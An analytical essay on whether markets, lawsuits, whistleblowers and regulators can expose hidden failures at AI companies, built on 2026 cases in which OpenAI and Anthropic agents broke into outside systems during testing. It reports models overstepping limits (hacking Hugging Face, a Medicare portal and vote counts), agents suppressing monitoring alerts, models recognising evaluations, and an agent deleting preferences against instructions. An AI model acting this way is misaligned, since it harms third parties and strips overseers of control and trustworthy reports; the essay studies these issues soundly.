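The dates show when a company did not know what its models had done, and when it knew but had not yet told anyone.

| Incident | Until the company knew | From then until it told the victim | From then until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 days | The victim already knew | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | At least 42 days |
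| Anthropic's first three | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth | 6 to 8 months | Up to 39 days | 9 to 39 days |

Most of the delay at Anthropic came before anyone knew about the break-ins. Only six of the 141,006 test runs in its first review involved a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six. Anthropic used an AI system to search the runs and identified the three incidents within a day, but it missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth. After finding that incident in August, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no other case as serious.

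These were undiscovered failures, but a company can also choose not to look. A company that never read its transcripts would appear to have concealed nothing. As in Dye's model of managers who may or may not have news, outsiders cannot tell whether a company knows of no failures or is withholding what it knows. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment before the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The allegation leaves open whether OpenAI noticed those signs, which matters a great deal here.

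One OpenAI episode looks more like concealment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about an incident involving a wiki for weeks and had kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the incident but said it had treated it as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), not as a security breach. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

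OpenAI also said that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A few weeks is short compared with Volkswagen's nine years. But if a company can decide that an incident is a research finding, it can also decide when, or whether, to tell the public.

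### Reasons to wait

Delaying disclosure can protect people, because criminals may exploit a flaw that a company announces in somebody else's system before the owner has repaired it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company to publish such a flaw if, for instance, the owner agrees, attackers are already exploiting it or the law requires disclosure. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment. It puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

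Protecting the victim of a breach is a reason to delay telling the public, but not to delay telling the victim. The Medicare portal stayed online until 15 September, at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, because Services Australia did not know about the flaw. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Hugging Face had already done this in July.

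The government was responsible for some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's email went to a public mailbox, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The agency was also wary of publicity. On 18 September its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". By then the portal was offline, so an announcement could no longer have helped anyone attack it. The prime minister made the breach public five days later. A company and its victim may both prefer silence. In this case, a minister released the correspondence to parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for it.

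Publishing quickly can also mean publishing mistakes. Anthropic published its July post six days after finding the incidents. The post described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, contrasted them with OpenAI's incident, and pointed out that Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. By then it had rerun the newest model from points midway through its test, and in most reruns the model continued the attack. The company concluded that its models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. It also reported that in a simulated version of one test, its two most recent models still took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the model involved in the original incident.

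Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that correction, because it required access to an unreleased model and the full transcripts. The company has since agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate for at least eight weeks. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees. Anthropic will allow those employees to share confidential information, whereas Theranos used confidentiality agreements to stop its employees from doing so.

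### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. A prospectus is part of the registration statement, so investors can sue if it leaves out required facts. Anthropic's prospectus is an early test of whether securities disclosure reveals what a private AI company has kept to itself.

News reports about Anthropic's IPO filing mostly repeated information that had been public for weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a wire story, reported a training pause of more than a month and "previously undisclosed" failures in which four models had reached outside systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) also described the four incidents as new.

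| Reported from the prospectus | Already public? |
|---|---|
| Four models reached outside systems | Yes: three on 30 July, the fourth on 9 September |
| Their sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours | Yes, on 9 September |
| Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination between models | Yes, on 9 September |
| The model in the January incident gained administrator access and read personal data | Yes, by 10 September |
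| Anthropic halted some security tests and paused riskier training environments | Yes, on 31 August |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new model for more than a month | Apparently not |

Journalists covered the incidents widely. Fortune reported the first three the day after Anthropic's post, in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026). OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of an article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, gives the details of the January incident.

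The new fact was that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic said it had waited so that it could better protect its intellectual property and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The materiality test makes this disclosure unsurprising, because a delay that threatens revenue matters to investors even if it endangers nobody.

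The pause is also a weak example of a concealed technical failure, because Anthropic was taking a precaution. Announcing that its defences needed work might have attracted thieves. Companies can also disclose a pause when they aren't selling shares, as OpenAI did in August without a prospectus.

Investors sued Alphabet and Facebook for describing risks as possible after they had already happened. Anthropic's prospectus at least avoided that problem. It warned that the company's models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also gave the recent security incidents as an example of unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so investors could read that something of the kind had already happened.

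The length of the warnings, about 94 pages, is less informative. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies new listings, as saying that long lists of risks are common in such filings. They also help protect a company from lawsuits. An earlier, confidential draft had about 80 pages of warnings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. SEC staff comment on drafts and normally publish their letters after the shares are sold, so these may show whether the staff asked for the additions.

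Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter thezvi, thought Anthropic still played down the danger in it. He thought the company treated misbehaviour by its models mostly as an ordinary business problem because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

### California sues OpenAI

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued the company on 16 November, though no court has tested his allegations.

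California's complaint against OpenAI says the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 such incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents.

Bonta's office calls these 80 "cyber incidents", which sounds worse than the evidence so far supports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. Some may be trivial, and others may be on hold until a victim makes repairs, so the gap does not prove concealment. But the public learned the total because a state official had asked for it.

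Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA from a CyberScoop report, says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI disputes that account. It says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one that it commissioned, notified the affected organisations and worked constructively with Bonta's office. It also says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. That last point may be true, but it is not a defence against the charge of obstruction.

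The state argues in part that OpenAI made misleading promises about safety, including that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. This argument resembles the rule on half-truths in securities law. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Publishing such findings gives a company's opponents evidence, so its lawyers have a reason to advise publishing less.

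California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each misleading statement, or each customer who saw one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order to change the company's practices. Either could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000.

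### One suit against five companies

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their allegations, like California's, are untested.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists incidents that the press had already reported. These include an OpenAI model's attempt to get into a digital library at the University of New Mexico, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to vote counts in Georgia. The complaint also quotes Anthropic's prospectus on the limits of insurance. It presents the passage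 as a statement made that week, but the passage was already in the October version.

So far the suit has publicised known failures but uncovered no new ones. That could change if it reaches discovery, when the plaintiffs could demand transcripts from all five companies. But California law lets private plaintiffs bring this kind of claim only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The groups are also seeking court orders instead of damages, so they cannot expect the kind of payment that made it worthwhile for the Meltons' lawyer to take apart two ignition switches.

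### The four tests

All the incidents in the first table became public within about eight months of happening. Once someone inside the company knew of a problem, it took from one day to at least six weeks to become public at OpenAI, and from six days to at most 39 days at Anthropic. The slowest of these exposures was faster than that of any commercial concealment except Sanlu's, which took about as long.

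No serious harm is known to have occurred before these failures came to light. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking skill. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records in Australia, and officials there rated the incident as low impact. In the worst of Anthropic's first three incidents, a model got into a database and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. This is a better record than Boeing's or Volkswagen's, but it is partly luck, because the failures came to light after the break-ins and nobody had limited in advance what the agents might find.

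A victim, a prime minister, the press, a government tester and the companies themselves revealed these failures. No short seller, investor or private plaintiff is known to have uncovered any of them. The only example from a rival is Cohere's claim about Alibaba, which concerned an attempt during a closed test. Competition may have helped indirectly, because Anthropic searched its records after reading about OpenAI's failure and urged other companies to do the same.

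Ranking the companies on this evidence would be unfair to those that looked hardest. Anthropic has four known break-ins partly because it reviewed its old test runs, and OpenAI has 80 known incidents partly because it reviewed its past runs and California asked for the results. A company that had not reviewed its runs, and that no investigator had questioned, would have a count of zero.

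## Can market discipline reach inside privately led AI companies?

When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, neither company's shares traded on an exchange. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI has not yet listed. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing because of the company's safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). By November its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

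Google's parent company and Meta have been publicly traded for years, and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, has been since June. But all three have other large businesses, so their shareholders might hardly notice a flaw in one AI model. Anthropic sells little except AI, so a serious flaw in one of its models is more likely to be material to investors.

### What shareholders can do

Shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's managers for hiding something, because seven founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Any four of them can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Issuing new shares does not dilute the special share's voting power. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, the share begins a 450-day process of lapsing. Other events,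 such as the dissolution of the founders' company, can end it too.

A trust meant to look after the public interest elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. Mowshowitz suggests in thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

Anthropic presents its leaders' control of the company as protection from market forces. It warned investors that those leaders might make decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Founders with that much control could disclose an expensive flaw without fearing for their jobs, but they could also hide one.

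Outside investors would not necessarily push for openness if they had more votes. At Meta, activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them until it agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that it had lost confidence in him, Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

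The listing made one kind of lawsuit much easier to bring. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh both only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. At the offer price, 2 percent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion. But courts have little experience with such suits, and directors have wide discretion in balancing the two interests. In 2025 Delaware also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, mostly to formal board papers, so investors may learn less than Boeing's shareholders did.

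### Too few shares to short

Short sellers need shares to borrow, but only about 6 percent of Anthropic's shares were free to trade at first, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Most existing shareholders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders had agreed not to sell for up to 365. Employees could sell a tenth of their holdings immediately.

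Dan Niles, a technology investor, tried to short the shares on the first day, when they were up about 30 percent, and again the next morning. He found none to borrow either time, he told CNBC in an interview summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains*. He thought the company was overpriced and did not mention safety.

If Niles had managed to short a share at $108, he would have been up about $20 at the next day's close of $88.30 (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Two weeks later, on 3 December, the price reached $123.20 (Mint, *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*), and he would have been down about $15. A flaw that reduced Anthropic's value by 2 percent would lower the share price by about $2, which is hard to trade on when the price moves this much for other reasons.

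Borrowing Anthropic shares to sell short should get easier. Up to 303 million more shares become available for sale on 15 December, and short interest was already rising as that date approached, according to *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*.

Investors have been betting against AI companies. S&P Global's *Short interest in IT stocks reaches 13-month high in January* (2026) linked a rise in short selling of technology shares to the cost of expanding AI. Schwab's *Short Interest Monitor* (2026) recorded one of June's biggest increases in short interest at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. In early November, short interest rose in 14 of the 16 AI stocks covered by Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November*. These bets mostly concern spending and valuation, and no short seller is known to have published a report on a hidden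 safety failure at a frontier AI company.

### What investors sue over

Lawsuits by groups of shareholders over AI are increasing quickly. The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) gives counts from three organisations that track them.

| Year | Cornerstone Research | NERA | The D&O Diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | – | – |
| 2024 | 15 | – | – |
| 2025 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| 2026, part of the year | 15 by midyear | 18 by midyear | 24 through September |

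Most of these suits concern exaggerated products or the cost of AI. Investors sued Apple for promoting a smarter version of its assistant, Siri, before it had one that worked. They sued Oracle over its statements about AI spending, and CoreWeave over whether it could meet demand. Oddity Tech, which sells cosmetics online, faced a suit after a short seller claimed in a report that its AI was little more than a questionnaire. The report resembles Hindenburg's work on Nikola, but the short seller accused Oddity of exaggerating what its AI could do, not of hiding a danger.

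The suit against Evolv Technologies comes closest to addressing a hidden safety failure. Evolv makes AI scanners that look for weapons at the entrances to schools and stadiums, and investors alleged that it had overstated how well they worked. In April 2026 the parties asked a court to approve a $15 million settlement. A scanner that misses a knife endangers people other than the buyer, so the suit shows that investors can have a reason to pursue a danger to third parties when the company's revenue depends on claims about how well its product works.

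Judges have dismissed many of the other cases, including suits against UiPath and GitLab, often because investors could not point to specific facts that made a statement false. An AI company's internal test records may contain those facts, but investors usually cannot demand the records until a judge has let the case proceed. The median case takes about a year and a half to reach a dismissal, and an AI company may have replaced the disputed model several times by then.

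### What customers and rivals can test

Anyone who pays for a released AI model can test it, and a rival can do so on a large scale. But outsiders cannot see the company's training runs, its internal test records, or the models it uses itself but has not released.

Even outsiders' tests of a released model may mislead. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that models may recognise when somebody is evaluating them, which limits what the results show. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without any engineer intending it, so the company may not know.

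A dispute in November shows what a customer can find. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, asked one of Google's models to check whether Anthropic's model, Claude, had sabotaged Keeper's code. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), he then published extracts from Claude's work logs. They appeared to show that Keeper's staff had told Claude to keep members' preferences about looks unless they reduced accuracy. One of Claude's helper agents set aside preferences about ethnicity as a "protected trait", and another did the same with skin tone. Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, but an agent deleted them hours later. Keeper estimated that about 6.5 percent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

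Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages code. No independent party is known to have checked the logs, and Kozloski put a leading question to Google's model, which also summarised the evidence. The events could also have come from confusion among several agents, one of which misunderstood an instruction. But Keeper could investigate because it owned the code and the logs, and a competing product made the search easy. A person harmed by somebody else's use of Claude would not have the code or the logs.

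A few large customers might learn more by asking, as Nissan did with Mitsubishi. Anthropic depends on a small number of large customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But investments also tie the leading AI companies together, which gives them less reason to expose one another. Google competes with Anthropic, rents it computing power, and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If Google exposed a scandal that took 10 percent off Anthropic's shares, it would lose more than $10 billion on that stake. OpenAI owns no such stake, so it has more to gain from exposing Anthropic.

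### Does the market reward safety?

Anthropic argues that market discipline does reach inside AI companies. In its prospectus, the company called safe AI a collective responsibility and predicted that "the market will reward it". Wang and Soni found that Anthropic described the returns on its safety spending as unclear and did not disclose how much it spent. The company had said earlier that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July.

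Market discipline can plausibly reduce dangers to customers. A bank that lets an AI agent into its payment system will pay more for one that reliably follows instructions. It has much less reason to pay for a model that is less likely to attack a stranger's computers during training. Similarly, companies that pollute generally suffer little reputational damage on top of their legal penalties.

Anthropic's share sale is weak evidence for this. The company had disclosed all four of its models' break-ins more than two months earlier, and investors still paid more than the $70 to $78 a share it had first proposed. They may have decided, reasonably, that the break-ins would not affect profits.

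Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to strict regulation. This shared risk gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet about a rival's failure, as German car makers might have done if they had known about Volkswagen's.

### What employees may say

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, refused to sign though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised after the report, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

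California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has since January 2026 protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

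Theranos's failure first reached the public through disclosures to journalists, which SB 53 does not protect. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on older laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects people who report dangers to public health or safety.

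Senators from both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry and stop companies from making them sign away their protection. As far as is known, Congress has not passed it.

Anthropic's listing brought its employees under a federal law that protects staff of listed companies who report suspected deception of shareholders. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in larger cases, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales's findings on health care suggest that such rewards encourage employees to report fraud. But an employee has to show that investors were deceived, and a danger to the public may not qualify.

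Employees' own shares give them a reason to delay revealing flaws. Suppose an engineer has $10 million of Anthropic shares and can sell only a tenth of them for now. If revealing a flaw would cut the share price by 10 percent, she could save up to $900,000 by keeping quiet until the lock-up ends and she can sell the rest.

Two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 have since warned the public about AI. Joe Benton wanted to inform the public from outside the company, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026). Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with human lives, but when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet". *Follow the Power*, by amuse on X, a newsletter hostile to his cause, points out that he revealed no hidden incident. Their warnings may still be correct, but they are predictions about where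 competition will lead, which don't require leaked documents.

### Reports to regulators

Employees are less important if the law makes companies report failures themselves. Three sets of rules now do so, or soon will.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office, or another authority in urgent cases |
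| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| The EU's code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

None of these rules makes the company tell the public. California will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

The definitions also leave gaps. Under SB 53, a company must report losing control of a model if somebody dies or is injured, and must report a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so a company could argue that it did not have to report them. The European code gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is unclear whether it would apply to a break-in at an Australian agency.

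California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which no customer or rival could test.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the code, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $1 billion, based on its revenue over the latest twelve months.

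### Evaluators by invitation

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents", as quoted in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could read the internal records that short sellers, customers and most plaintiffs never see.

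Progress since then has been modest. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic kept the commitment in its prospectus but made any slowing of AI development conditional on the whole industry. The most concrete step is METR's investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins, but METR is not known to have published its findings. OpenAI is not known to have embedded an evaluator yet.

Who pays evaluators can affect what they report, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat showed. METR refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer, alleges METR still has a conflict of interest because some of its funding comes from philanthropies connected to Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Protos reported the claim without checking it, and Moskovitz says all his Anthropic shares belong to his foundation. The allegation includes no evidence that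 METR softened a finding.

A more basic weakness is that the companies choose their evaluators and decide how much those evaluators can see. The September pledges don't require random assignment or repeat checks, both of which the Gujarat experiment used. A company can also withdraw an evaluator's invitation, whereas a regulator would not need one.

### Private companies or a state project?

Some people expect the American government to take over developing the most powerful AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would end up running its own project, partly because companies could not protect their models from foreign spies. A single project would also remove the pressure to beat domestic rivals.

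A classified project would close most of the channels described here. It would have no shares to short, the government could withhold evidence from lawsuits as a state secret, and an employee who spoke to a journalist could go to prison. The private contractors at Hanford kept the government's nuclear secrets for decades under similar rules.

The National Security Agency's tests of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, are a small recent example. In June Senator Mark Warner said that a general had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". The journalist who made the remark famous later warned against taking it literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The agency has not published its results, so the public has only this second-hand remark. Still, Congress learned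 something about the tests, and a senator was able to repeat it publicly.

Private companies also decide whom to warn. When Anthropic judged Mythos dangerous, it told 12 technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that these included no labour union or AI accountability group. Anthropic had a reason to start with organisations that could repair software, since a wider warning might have helped attackers, but the people who depended on that software had no say in whom it warned.

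With several companies, somebody is more likely to expose a failure, but somebody is also more likely to cause one. As Sah and Stiglitz argue, independent decision-makers approve more bad projects. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing a disastrous model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single state project that was just as careful. On these numbers, private development is safer only if secrecy would make the state project more than four times as likely to fail as each company. That is possible, given the Soviet record, but nobody has measured it. If the companies use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one fails is below 23 percent.

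Competition may also raise each company's 5 percent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down.

Market discipline mostly works after something has gone wrong. After 346 deaths, Boeing paid and then repaired the 737 MAX, and other manufacturers could learn from it. Aviation can improve this way because each crash does limited damage. An AI failure might do more damage than its maker could pay for. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so its shareholders would lose the same amount in a $2 trillion disaster as in a $20 trillion one. Mowshowitz remarks that if an AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. A short seller who had foreseen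 this could not collect, so investors have no reason to look for that danger or include it in the share price.
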